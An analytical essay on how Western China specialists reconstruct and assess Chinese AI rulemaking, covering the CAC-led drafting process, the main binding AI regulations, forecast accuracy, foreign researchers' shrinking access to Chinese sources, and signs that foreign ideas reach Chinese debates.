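# Can outsiders understand or influence Chinese AI policy? What Western China specialists have found

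## How China makes AI rules, and who studies them from outside

China was the first country to bring into force detailed, binding rules on common uses of artificial intelligence. It first regulated the algorithms that choose what people see online, then synthetic images and chatbots, and in 2026 AI companions. The rules come from the Party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government together, with the Party holding the real power. Much of the rule-making happens out of public view, and a small group of Western specialists has spent years trying to reconstruct it from documents, state media and conversations.

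Their work bears on whether outsiders can know how Chinese AI policy comes about and whether they can affect it. People often confuse these two questions, but an answer to one does not settle the other. An analyst may read a draft regulation well enough to predict the final text and still be unable to change it. A foreign idea may enter a Chinese rule because a Chinese professor read about it, while the foreigner who had the idea knows nothing of the drafting and never hears of the result. Understanding does matter for judging claims of influence, because crediting a foreigner with a change requires knowing roughly what the drafters would have written anyway.

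### The specialists and the belief they dispute

Matt Sheehan is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. He works from Chinese regulations, state newspapers and technical standards, and from interviews with people who advised on draft rules or had to comply with the final ones. He writes mainly for officials and regulators outside China, especially American ones.

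Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter, ChinAI, whose readers include AI researchers and policy people. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), which he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, draws on his own translations, published figures and conversations with people who had dealt with Chinese companies and institutions.

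Helen Toner works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that translates Chinese policy documents and gathers data on Chinese research, talent and investment, chiefly for the US government. She studied China's AI industry from Beijing before joining CSET, and later sat on the board of OpenAI. All three publish in English for readers mostly outside China, so any effect their work has on Beijing must be indirect.

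They argue against the belief that Xi Jinping, or a single central plan, decides everything. If that were true, understanding Chinese AI policy would mean guessing what Xi thinks, and influencing it would mean reaching him.

Ding took his evidence from the development plans of 2016 and 2017. One of these, under the label "Internet Plus", gave four bodies the job of advancing the AI industry: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency; the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST); the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT); and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Then in July 2017 the State Council, roughly China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which is usually what foreigners mean when they speak of a master plan. It called for an implementation office under MOST and did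 not mention the other three bodies. By December MIIT had issued its own three-year action plan, and when the implementation office was eventually set up, fifteen agencies were involved in the work.

Ding read this as the start of a turf war, and there was a precedent. Some 2,000 officials, researchers and managers helped draft an earlier national science plan, and the quarrel between scientists and ministries grew so bitter that prominent Chinese scientists aired it in a special issue of *Nature* in 2004. Cities and companies also had their own interests. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council's plan appeared, and headhunters for city governments and technology firms toured foreign universities. Ding argued that everyone else responds to the central government's broad signals in whatever way suits them, though he did not deny that it plays an important guiding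 role.

Ding was writing about plans to promote an industry, where every agency wants a share of the money. Restricting an industry might work quite differently. He also inferred much of the infighting from which agencies a document named and which it omitted, and he spoke only of "some evidence".

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) examines China's restrictions on AI and finds no sign that Xi micromanaged them, though he does micromanage some other matters. He gave feedback on plans to crack down on private tutoring, decided to cancel the stock-market listing of the finance company Ant Group, and tied himself personally to the "zero COVID" lockdowns. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they had not done so for the AI rules. The texts also lacked the hard-line treatment of trade-offs that usually marks his interventions, and Sheehan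 could often trace individual provisions to think tanks and academics. In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the general direction and acts as a final check on policy. He declared in 2018 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, left others to work out what that meant, and can count on nobody adopting a measure that contradicts his expressed wishes.

Two of those three reasons are arguments from silence. A private instruction would leave no trace in state media, and a mild regulation could have a mild instruction behind it. Tracing the provisions gives better evidence because it identifies who supplied the content, but it covers the rules of 2021 to 2023, and the leadership has since paid closer attention to AI. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), Sheehan and Scott Singer, who together direct Carnegie's China AI work, describe a Politburo study session at which Xi warned of unprecedented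 risks, and treat it as one sign of rising concern. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide he wrote after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Sheehan still holds that the bodies above the ministries matter a great deal for political direction and approval but seldom handle regulatory detail.

### The policy funnel

Sheehan describes Chinese AI rulemaking as a "policy funnel" in which an issue passes through four layers before becoming a rule, rather than being settled by a single decision-maker. China's first binding AI rule, the regulation on recommendation algorithms, illustrates all four layers.

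Real-world roots are at the top. These are a change in technology, business or society that creates a problem, and the economic and political conditions that limit how regulators can respond. Here the change was Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. By 2016 Toutiao had become China's most popular news app by letting an algorithm pick each user's stories.

Xi's worldview and Party ideology form the next layer, which determines whether officials see a problem and what kind of problem they see. Since 1949 the Party had largely decided which stories the public saw first, and it could always hold a person responsible for the choice. In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that his platform did not need an editor-in-chief and was not meant to instil values. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the Party's flagship newspaper,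 replied that editors-in-chief were needed more than ever in an age of algorithms.

The next stage is what Sheehan calls the world of ideas, where scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over problems and remedies. Debate is very tightly limited on Taiwan but fairly open on AI regulation, which is technical and new enough that ministries and state firms have not spent decades defending positions on it. Sheehan (2024) gives an example in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food-delivery riders whose apps set such short deadlines that they ran red lights to meet them. The article drew on years of work by Chinese labour sociologists and caused a public outcry. Within a year the CAC, which has no evident concern with labour rights, had added protections for workers with algorithm-set schedules to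 its regulation. Advisers to the drafting told Sheehan that the article prompted this, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between the two texts would be.

The Party and state bureaucracies come last, turning ideas into articles of regulation and bargaining over them. The CAC alone issued the draft on recommendation algorithms. The State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority, also signed the final version, which added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Sheehan thinks the antitrust authority most likely asked for the clause, but he is inferring this from the timing and the subject.

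Sheehan cautions that the layers are porous, that rules "pinball" back and forth between them, and that their order and importance vary from case to case. The delivery riders' cause, for example, arrived from the world of ideas after the bureaucracy had already been working on recommendation algorithms for more than a year. The funnel is therefore most useful as a list of places to look for influences on a rule. A model this loose is hard to refute, and its value for prediction has to be judged by how accurate the specialists' forecasts have been.

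### From draft to final text

The process inside the bureaucracy follows a more fixed order. In 2024, Sheehan reconstructed this process for the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis (the Chinese regulatory term for AI-generated or AI-edited content). He noted that most of it happens behind closed doors and that other regulations may not follow it exactly.

| Step | What happens | What outsiders can see |
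|---|---|---|
| Expert consultation | A CAC bureau seeks advice from academics, think tanks and companies, and may ask some advisers to draft passages | Some of it: certain scholars publicise their role |
| Circulation within the CAC | Other bureaus comment on the draft | Little or nothing |
| First ministry round | Relevant ministries and agencies comment | Little or nothing |
| Public comment | The CAC publishes the draft and invites responses | The whole draft, the deadline and the address for comments |
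| Second ministry round | Ministries and agencies comment on the revised draft | Little or nothing |
| Final text | The CAC issues the regulation, often with co-signatories | The whole text and the list of signatories |

The CAC consults more widely than the top-down picture suggests. It knows a lot about controlling online content but less about the technical and legal side of AI, so it turns to experts, sometimes more than a hundred for a single regulation. These consultations range from informal exchanges to workshops and commissioned reports, and the CAC sometimes sets up a formal "expert drafting small group". Whom it consults depends partly on which of its dozen or more bureaus is in charge, because each bureau head has their own network, and some lean towards lawyers and others towards engineers.

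Much of the research in this field relies on small clues. For example, no regulation names its lead bureau, but a call for comments can indicate which one it was. When the Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published draft rules on AI companions on 27 December 2025, it asked the public to send letters to its Network Management Technology Bureau by 25 January. By Sheehan's rule of thumb, that bureau probably led the drafting, whereas the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis seem to have come from the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law.

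Outsiders can also compare a draft rule with its final version. In April 2023 the CAC's draft on generative AI required providers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which nobody training a model on scraped web text could do. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, and companies, including Baidu, lobbied quietly. The final version in July was markedly softer and, according to Singer and Sheehan, reflected many of the experts' suggestions. Outsiders cannot read the ministries' comments, which may have mattered as much as the scholars' proposals or more.

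Rulemaking continues after a regulation's text is final. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, describe how regulators increasingly write general requirements into regulations and leave definitions and tests to technical standards, chiefly those of TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. Regulators can also change how they apply a rule. The rule on recommendation algorithms created an algorithm registry, a government database in which companies file information about certain algorithms. Formally, filing did not require approval. But Sheehan reports that in 2023 regulators began withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a generative model was safe, and the registry came to work rather like a licensing system. The regulation's wording on this had not changed, so someone who read only the text would have missed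 the shift.

### The agencies and the rules in 2026

The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy after the 2017 plan, the Cyberspace Administration of China took over during the crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022, and the National Development and Reform Commission gained influence after the leadership concluded from ChatGPT that China had fallen behind. In his 2026 guide, Sheehan describes the current arrangement but warns that turf wars are very hard to read from outside and that parts of his account are informed speculation.

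The CAC still leads the writing and enforcement of binding AI rules. It is close to the top leadership because it serves as the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. For most of its time regulating AI, it focused on political content, but over about the past two years it has turned to psychological harm, AI-enabled cyber attacks and the risks of AI agents.

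The NDRC coordinates AI policy across the ministries and leads the AI+ plan for spreading AI through the economy. The leadership never announced the coordinating role, and Sheehan could not establish how it works or how well. One outward sign of the role is that the NDRC has signed key regulations second, after the CAC, since mid-2023. Signature order is one measure of influence in the Chinese system. When the two agencies and MIIT issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026, DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* listed them in the same order.

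MOST has stepped back from rule-making. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has housed the office of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, and it now advises the leadership on scientific strategy and funds major projects. MIIT handles industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's rules and does much of the technical work behind them, partly through its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The Ministry of Public Security handles law enforcement, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads on AI diplomacy. The people with power are often not the ones with experience of foreigners, so it isn't obvious which of these bodies a foreigner can usefully talk to.

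Between them these agencies have produced five main binding rules on AI:

- **Recommendation algorithms** (issued December 2021, in force March 2022): users may switch off personalised recommendations, and platforms must steer promoted content towards official values.
- **Deep synthesis** (issued November 2022, in force January 2023): providers must watermark AI-generated or AI-edited content, and label it conspicuously where it might mislead.
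- **Generative AI** (issued July 2023, in force August 2023): content controls and registration duties extend to chatbots and similar services.
- **Labelling** (issued March 2025, in force September 2025): AI-generated content must carry visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata.
- **AI companions** (issued April 2026, in force July 2026): special limits apply to services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally.

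The last of these went through the usual sequence. The CAC published the draft alone, then issued the final text with the NDRC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the antitrust authority (Geopolitechs, *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, 2026).

Besides the five, China has some narrower measures, including a regulation on facial recognition. In spring 2026 ten departments also issued trial rules that require ethics reviews of risky AI work. The law firm Latham & Watkins dates their issue to 20 March, while Han Kun (2026), a Chinese firm, says they were published and in force on 2 April. In October 2025 an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law brought AI into a national statute for the first time, according to the legal publisher Chambers. China does not yet have a comprehensive AI law. The State Council said in 2023 that it would begin preparing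 one, and China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) reported in July that China intends to speed up its legislation on AI.

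## What Chinese documents reveal, and how forecasts from them fared

The Party-state publishes more about AI than its reputation for secrecy suggests, including plans, draft rules, technical standards, manuals for companies, and newspaper articles that show what worries the leadership. Outsiders mainly translate this material for people who can't read Chinese or, as Sheehan does, break finished regulations into parts and look for the source of each.

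### Translation

After about a year of translating for ChinAI, Ding described a "language asymmetry" between the two countries. Chinese technology outlets, which compete fiercely for readers, translated and analysed DeepMind and OpenAI's breakthroughs within a day or two of their announcement, but very little was translated from Chinese into English. For example, the Chinese investment writer Li Guofei interviewed Tencent insiders and reported in an essay that the company's departments treated customer data as private property and that very few engineers worked solely on improving its algorithms. Western journalists were writing at the time that China's technology giants were outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Anyone who read Chinese could have found Li's essay, but few people writing about a Chinese AI threat had found it.

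The gap has since narrowed, at least for official texts. CSET's translation team and DigiChina, a Stanford University project, have translated Chinese laws and policy documents into English. In 2023, Sheehan wrote that translations and analyses often appeared within days of a document's release, whereas ten years earlier Western commentators had mostly ignored Chinese technology policy. ChinAI covers the essays, interviews and commentary that projects focused on official texts tend to leave out.

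A translation doesn't show how much a text matters in China. For ChinAI's issue 308, readers voted for an editorial from the *Beijing Cultural Review* that praised the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and attacked American "runaway tech capital". Lu translated and analysed it in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*. In his introduction, Ding warned that some of the editorial's comparisons were crude, but thought it worth reading because the journal is an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals. American readers can learn from it what some of those intellectuals think, but not whether anyone at the CAC agrees. Readers' votes also probably favour striking articles over typical ones. Even reading a lot of the other side's work doesn't guarantee understanding it. Ding has also written about how Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy.

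### Reverse engineering

Sheehan uses a method he calls reverse engineering. He splits the final text of a regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then traces each one back through the layers of the policy funnel.

Sheehan treats the frequency of a term in state media as a rough proxy for the Party's interest in it. Distinctive terms are the easiest to trace, and the Chinese phrase for "algorithmic recommendation" was rare enough that he could follow it through state newspapers. Between 2014 and 2016 it appeared once every couple of months, usually as a passing mention in a business story. Mentions then increased and became more critical, and in September 2017 the *People's Daily* website published three articles on consecutive days attacking recommendation algorithms.

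Obscure documents can be as useful as famous ones. From a slide deck on an industry alliance's website, Sheehan learned that the CAC had asked the alliance in early 2019 to set up a technical committee, which went on to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee included both in a long list of legal problems to deal with by 2025, and binding rules on both followed within two years. Under the text of the rule on recommendation algorithms, companies need only enter basic facts in the algorithm registry, but screenshots in a user manual posted by the CAC show that they must also list the datasets they trained on and disclose any use of biometric data. A draft technical standard of October 2023 set numerical limits that the regulation on generative AI lacked. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset,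 and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable.

### The delivery workers' clause

The protections for delivery riders in Article 20 of the rule on recommendation algorithms illustrate the whole method. The article requires companies that dispatch work by algorithm to protect workers' rights to pay and rest, and to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay and hours.

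By 2020 about six million people in China delivered restaurant food, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, together had 98 percent of the market. Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and other sociologists surveyed these riders and worked out how the apps controlled their working day. The magazine *Renwu* based its September 2020 exposé on their findings. In one scene, a rider sees a bus kill another rider at a junction and doesn't stop, because his own order is late.

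The article spread quickly, and the companies tried to calm the anger. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible delivery time. Many commentators dismissed these as cosmetic changes that moved the burden onto customers. A leading television anchor called for more government oversight, and newspapers attached to different parts of the Party-state proposed different remedies, from changing the algorithms to changing the riders' contracts.

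The following summer, on 7 July 2021, the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the antitrust authority and the CAC, told platforms to stop setting delivery times with "the strictest algorithm" and use a "moderate" one. On 27 August the CAC published its draft rule on recommendation algorithms, which included the protections for workers.

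Someone with only these texts would probably trace Article 20 to the July guidance. The guidance was weeks old, the CAC had helped to lead it, and the State Council's wording on orders and pay closely resembles the clause. The texts can't show whether *Renwu* caused the guidance or merely came before it. Riders were already striking more often before the *Renwu* article appeared, and in January 2021 one set himself on fire over unpaid wages. The case for *Renwu*'s influence therefore depends on what advisers to the drafting told Sheehan. Their account is easier to believe because they credited a magazine rather than themselves, though advisers may like to think that public debate shapes regulation.

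The clause had some effect. An engineering manager at one of the two companies told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan stated in its registry filing that its system makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. Sheehan didn't try to measure whether riders' lives improved, but the anecdotal evidence he mentions suggests their work is still gruelling and precarious.

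Reverse engineering has its own bias, because it starts from clauses that survived and so finds the ideas that succeeded. If a sociologist's proposal was dropped after a ministry commented on it, there is no clause like Article 20 for researchers to trace. The method may therefore make the world of ideas look more powerful than it is.

### How the forecasts fared

Hindsight makes it easy to find a path to a known result. Sheehan also meant his model to help predict what would come next. He and Ding both made forecasts in the summer of 2023 that we can now check.

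In *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview published in June 2023, Ding predicted that regulators would relax the training-data provisions in the CAC's April draft on generative AI but keep the duty to censor politically sensitive output. Many Western commentators feared the draft would cripple Chinese developers. Ding replied that Chinese regulators often soften their drafts, and gave the example of the cybersecurity law, where they had relaxed requirements to store data inside China. The final text, published in July, proved him right on both provisions. His forecast was better than taking the draft at face value, though it wasn't very risky, since it had a precedent and looked only about a month ahead.

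Ding was less accurate about what companies would do next. He thought the burden of censorship might push them from public chatbots towards business software. According to Singer and Sheehan, companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Developers evidently found the controls bearable, and the CAC became more confident that they worked.

Sheehan made longer-range forecasts in July 2023, just after the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft AI law that year. He cautioned that there were no firm deadlines, but thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision. Even on the slowest of these timelines, the law would have been finished by about mid-2026.

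China has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Singer and Sheehan explain that it put off the law while it was trying to catch up with American AI, and made incremental changes to its existing rules. Work on the law revived in 2026, but without a date for passing it. On 11 May the State Council published a legislative plan that called for faster work on a comprehensive law. The Standing Committee of the national legislature published a more cautious plan the same day, under which the relevant bodies should research and draft AI legislation and the committee would consider it when circumstances allowed. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told *Legal Daily* in July that China is regulating particular fields first and will pass a unified law once conditions are ripe. On 3 November an NDRC official again promised to speed up "foundational and comprehensive"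 legislation, and Caixin, a Chinese business news outlet, noted that the country still had no unified AI law.

Sheehan had good documentary evidence for his timetable, since the State Council had announced the work. But a legislative plan records what the leadership intends at the time, and a law can stay on the list for years if priorities change. The 2023 announcement looked at least as firm as the promises of May and November, so predicting a law in 2027 from those promises calls for caution.

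Sheehan's forecasts about the agencies had mixed results. He thought that MOST might regain influence as regulators turned to the underlying technology, and that the CAC's lead might weaken as AI rules moved beyond online content. MOST gained standing within the Party, but in his 2026 guide Sheehan describes its role in domestic AI regulation as largely indirect. MOST had led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews, but MIIT took charge when the reviews became a regulation. The CAC is still the lead regulator and has widened its interests well beyond content. It gained a rival in the NDRC, which Sheehan's 2023 paper did not name among the significant agencies.

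Sheehan was right that China would keep issuing targeted rules, as it has since done on labelling and AI companions. Overall, the forecasts were good on how regulators work but poor on timing and on which ministry would gain influence. The sample is very small, and most of the forecasts were hedged with "may" or "could", which makes them hard to score strictly.

Ding's 2023 view of Chinese technology is now out of date. He told an interviewer that Westerners consistently overrated Chinese AI. He had helped with a review, covering 2020 to 2022, of 26 large language models from Chinese labs, and estimated that the labs had needed one and a half to two years to match OpenAI's 2020 model, GPT-3. He had found no published Chinese use of the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT, and thought that Chinese companies could not benefit from open-source methods at the time. In early 2025 the Chinese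 company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which Singer and Sheehan describe as comparable to the most advanced American systems. China has since become the leading source of openly downloadable models, though the best American models remain some months ahead.

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels behind, so an analyst who misjudges the technology is likely to misjudge the next rules too. They add that this pattern has become less helpful for forecasting because China now has both strong AI companies and a weak economy, which pull policy in opposite directions. They expect Beijing's moves to be harder to anticipate than ever.

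### What the documents leave out

Official texts reveal least about relations between agencies. A list of signatories shows the outcome of a negotiation but not what any agency conceded. The clearest example is the NDRC's unannounced coordinating role. Someone reading only the documents could at most have guessed at it from the signatures. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group on AI, but could not confirm it.

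Even when a term's history is well documented, the documents may not show how it reached the drafters. "Deep synthesis", a term Tencent had promoted, was absent from state media before 2020 but appeared in the title of a CAC draft by January 2022. Sheehan writes that how it got there "remains a mystery". Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or the drafters may have picked up a phrase already in circulation. Advisers' testimony settled a similar question in the delivery workers' case, but Sheehan had no such testimony for "deep synthesis".

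### Access to the sources

All of this work depends on foreigners having access to Chinese documents, which has become less certain since 2023. That spring, foreign subscribers lost access to parts of CNKI, China's main academic database. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) listed the losses as dissertations, conference proceedings, the national census and statistical yearbooks. Researchers told the outlet they could keep working despite the restrictions.

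American research may have helped cause the cut. The *Wall Street Journal*, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported that a series of US think-tank studies had alarmed senior Chinese officials. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* reports that the *Journal* named CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and described the studies as at least part of the reason. The officials were concerned about work on sensitive subjects such as cooperation between the Chinese military and private organisations, which is quite different from the study of AI regulation.

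In *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*, CSET acknowledged that the *Journal* had named it and confirmed that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March. This confirms that access was restricted, but not why. In TIME, CSET researchers defended their work as accurate and responsible, and CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argued that less information would make miscalculation more likely.

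The CAC gave a different reason. According to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*, the agency announced a security review of CNKI, citing the personal and sensitive industrial data in the database and new rules on sending data abroad. Both explanations could be true, since alarm over foreign research could have made an ordinary review stricter, and no public document shows how much each mattered. If the *Journal*'s sources were right, outsiders did influence Chinese policy, but the result was the opposite of what they wanted.

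Much of the cut in CNKI access was temporary. California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) reports that the University of California regained access to its suspended databases, including dissertations, census data and yearbooks, in March and April 2024. Some journal articles had disappeared in the meantime, which CNKI attributed to a separate copyright review.

The restrictions have since spread to government websites. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested access to 13,508 official Chinese sites in November 2025 using connections in 14 countries and territories. He argues that local officials are each responding in their own way to pressure from higher authorities over cybersecurity, rather than following one central order. In China, cybersecurity includes concern about foreigners collecting and combining public data.

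*China's Reverse Firewall* (Li, 2026) reported in June that several Chinese government websites had recently become inaccessible from many places abroad. The problem drew wider attention when researchers could not open the Central Party School's website to check reports that Cai Qi had become its president. The same month, ChinaFile and MERICS, a German institute for the study of China, brought together scholars, journalists and people from industry to discuss the new risks of researching China (ChinaFile, *Secure Research on and in China*, 2026).

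Foreigners will probably still be able to read the AI regulations themselves, because companies need to read them to comply. They are more likely to lose access to the documents that reverse engineering depends on, which show where a rule came from, such as dissertations, local notices and an obscure committee's slides.

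## Signs that foreign ideas reach Chinese debates and rules

In 2024 Sheehan argued that China's willingness to absorb foreign ideas gives American actors a channel for engagement "and even influence". He had found American material in the history of China's first two AI rules, on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. Chinese scholars have spent decades studying how other countries handled problems that China was about to face, and Eastern European economists and Japanese industrial planners influenced some of the leading scholars. Sheehan considers this openness an advantage for Chinese regulators, who will adopt useful ideas whether they come from rivals or friends.

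It is fairly easy to show that Chinese experts and journalists read foreign work, but much harder to show that it changed a rule.

### American research in the deepfake debate

Chinese state media first mentioned deepfakes in August 2018, when *Science and Technology Daily* reported on an American military research project to detect fake videos. The subject reached the wider public in February 2019, after someone using the name "Face Change Bro" replaced one famous actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1990s television drama.

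According to Sheehan, almost every early state-media article on deepfakes cited American research. In its coverage of the face-swap scandal, *Beijing Youth Daily* used a video explainer from the Carnegie Endowment, where Sheehan works. Other journalists drew on technical work from New York University, reports by American think tanks, and a fake video of Barack Obama that BuzzFeed had made with the director Jordan Peele. This coverage appeared while relations between China and the United States were getting worse.

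American research is much less visible in the law that followed. In April 2019 a subcommittee of China's legislature announced amendments to the civil code that banned the use of fabricated images to infringe a person's rights over their likeness, explaining that "some ministries" had asked it to deal with face-swapping. That November the CAC issued its first rules against deepfakes, about two months after the public outcry over Zao, a Chinese face-swapping app that had quickly reached the top of Apple's Chinese app store. Sheehan thinks the outcry probably prompted the rules. American work may have taught Chinese officials what deepfakes were and how to detect them, but the timing depended on events in China, and Sheehan doesn't trace any clause of these measures to an American text.

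Ding saw a similar pattern in Chinese AI laboratories. About half of the 20 or so language models he had looked at by 2023 came with a discussion of ethics, governance or safety, mostly about bias, fairness and toxic content. His impression was that many of the concerns about bias and fairness had spread from Western organisations, whereas concern about privacy came from the Chinese public, but he said the question needed more systematic study. Adding a section on bias to a technical paper takes little effort, so it is weak evidence that a laboratory builds its models differently.

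### New York's directory and the algorithm registry

A specific American example may have influenced the algorithm registry. While the CAC was consulting experts on the rule for recommendation algorithms, one of them pointed to a directory that New York City had recently created after the mayor ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used in making decisions. Each entry explains in basic terms what an algorithm does, how it works and what types of data it uses. One entry describes a model for assessing teachers, which predicts their students' results from factors such as poverty, disability and earlier results, then compares the predictions with the actual results.

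The public entries in China's registry look much like those in New York's directory, but if the CAC did borrow from New York, it left out the scrutiny of government. New York's directory covers only public agencies, so citizens can use it to check on their government. China's registry covers the algorithms of private companies. Citizens learn a little about those companies from it, but the state learns far more, because the CAC publishes only a fraction of what companies file.

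The registry may also have a Chinese origin. In 2016 a student died after receiving a bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. At a forum on the controversy, the legal scholar Liu Deliang proposed a registry of algorithms that would include Baidu's. He argued that without one, neither the public nor regulators could know whether the company had tampered with its search results for money. Sheehan found no earlier public call for such a registry. In 2019 Liu told *Legal Daily* that companies should have to disclose their algorithms.

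The CAC might have arrived at the idea without either of them. The Chinese state has long kept registers of everything from construction projects to the colour of each car, and the CAC set one up for blockchains in 2019.

Liu made his proposal years before anyone in the CAC's consultations brought up New York's directory, so the directory can't have started the Chinese discussion. But it may have influenced the registry's form. The first entries, which the CAC published in August 2022, included a simple description of how each algorithm worked. Earlier Chinese registries had not made such details public, and this is the feature that most resembles New York's directory. Sheehan's only evidence for the influence is that one expert raised the example, and he presents New York only as a possible inspiration.

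### Tencent and "deep synthesis"

Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, had far better access to Chinese regulators than any foreigner, but it still could not control how they used its ideas. It also owns streaming platforms, a film studio and some successful online games, all of which stood to gain from AI-generated media. By early 2020 the authorities had singled out deepfakes for regulation, and a rule aimed at abuses could easily have restricted these businesses too.

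In May 2020 Tencent's in-house policy institute published a report on deepfakes. Its researchers called "deepfake" an "amateur and unscientific" name for AI-generated content in general and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. They accepted that some regulation might be necessary but urged governments not to hurry. They also summarised American and European bills alongside China's own rules, so American and European ideas reached Chinese policy circles partly through a Chinese company with its own reasons for choosing what to emphasise.

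The CAC adopted the term Tencent wanted, but Tencent's report may also have made the rule broader. To show how useful the technology could be, the company's researchers had described many kinds of generated media besides deepfakes, and the CAC used a similarly wide definition that included text and image enhancement. Sheehan suggests that the report may have partly backfired, though he allows that regulators may have been planning a broad rule anyway. Because of this breadth, the rule already covered text generation when OpenAI released ChatGPT, five days after the CAC and its co-signatories signed the final version.

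### Chinese readers of Western AI safety essays

More recent evidence concerns the risks of AI systems much more capable than today's. In May 2026 the online magazine AI Frontiers published a study by Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who had been a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Duff collected 61 articles, posts and discussions from mainland China about four Western essays, all of which predict superintelligent AI within a few years:

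- ***Situational Awareness***, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for a government project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb, to keep the United States ahead.
- ***Superintelligence Strategy***, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from building superintelligence.
- ***AI 2027***, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario of a race between the United States and China.
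- ***The Adolescence of Technology***, by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

Duff found more than 20 sources each on *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, 13 on *Situational Awareness* and six on *Superintelligence Strategy*. Most of these sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. He estimates that Chinese coverage of each of the two most popular essays reached more than a million readers, and that coverage of the other two reached hundreds of thousands. The best summaries came from AI Era and Synced, two specialist WeChat accounts with millions of followers each. There was little state-affiliated coverage. *The Paper*, a state media outlet, covered two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third.

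In 85 percent of the sources, the writers took no position on the essay. Duff calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", which is more generous than that figure supports. An editor can publish an accurate summary of a striking prediction without believing it. Duff also doesn't explain how he found or selected his sources. Searching for articles about an essay will turn up people who thought it worth discussing, so the sample can't show how much attention these ideas get in Chinese debate as a whole.

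His evidence on what Chinese writers left out is more informative. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned US-China competition, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for *AI 2027*, whose plot depends on that race, and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. One translator replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that left out the paragraph singling out the Party as a threat. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", though he is among the best-known American advocates of restricting chip sales to China.

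Duff thinks writers and editors probably made most of these cuts themselves. The original essays are freely accessible in China, and some Chinese writers discussed the passages about their country, which would be odd if the state had ordered everyone to remove them. Editors may also have judged that their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics. Many Chinese readers therefore read the argument about machines escaping human control without the argument that America must stay ahead of China. The cuts make the technical warning easier to spread, but readers may not realise what its author wants governments to do about it.

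To explain how ideas get from readers to regulators, Duff relies on Sheehan's account of how Chinese experts bring foreign debates into rulemaking. He adds that the commentators at AI Era and Synced "may have significant influence" over policymakers, but gives no example of an official who acted on one of the essays. Sheehan's cases are also rather different, because New York's directory was a ready-made example for officials who already had a rule to write, whereas an essay on superintelligence is useful only to a regulator who already thinks superintelligence is a problem.

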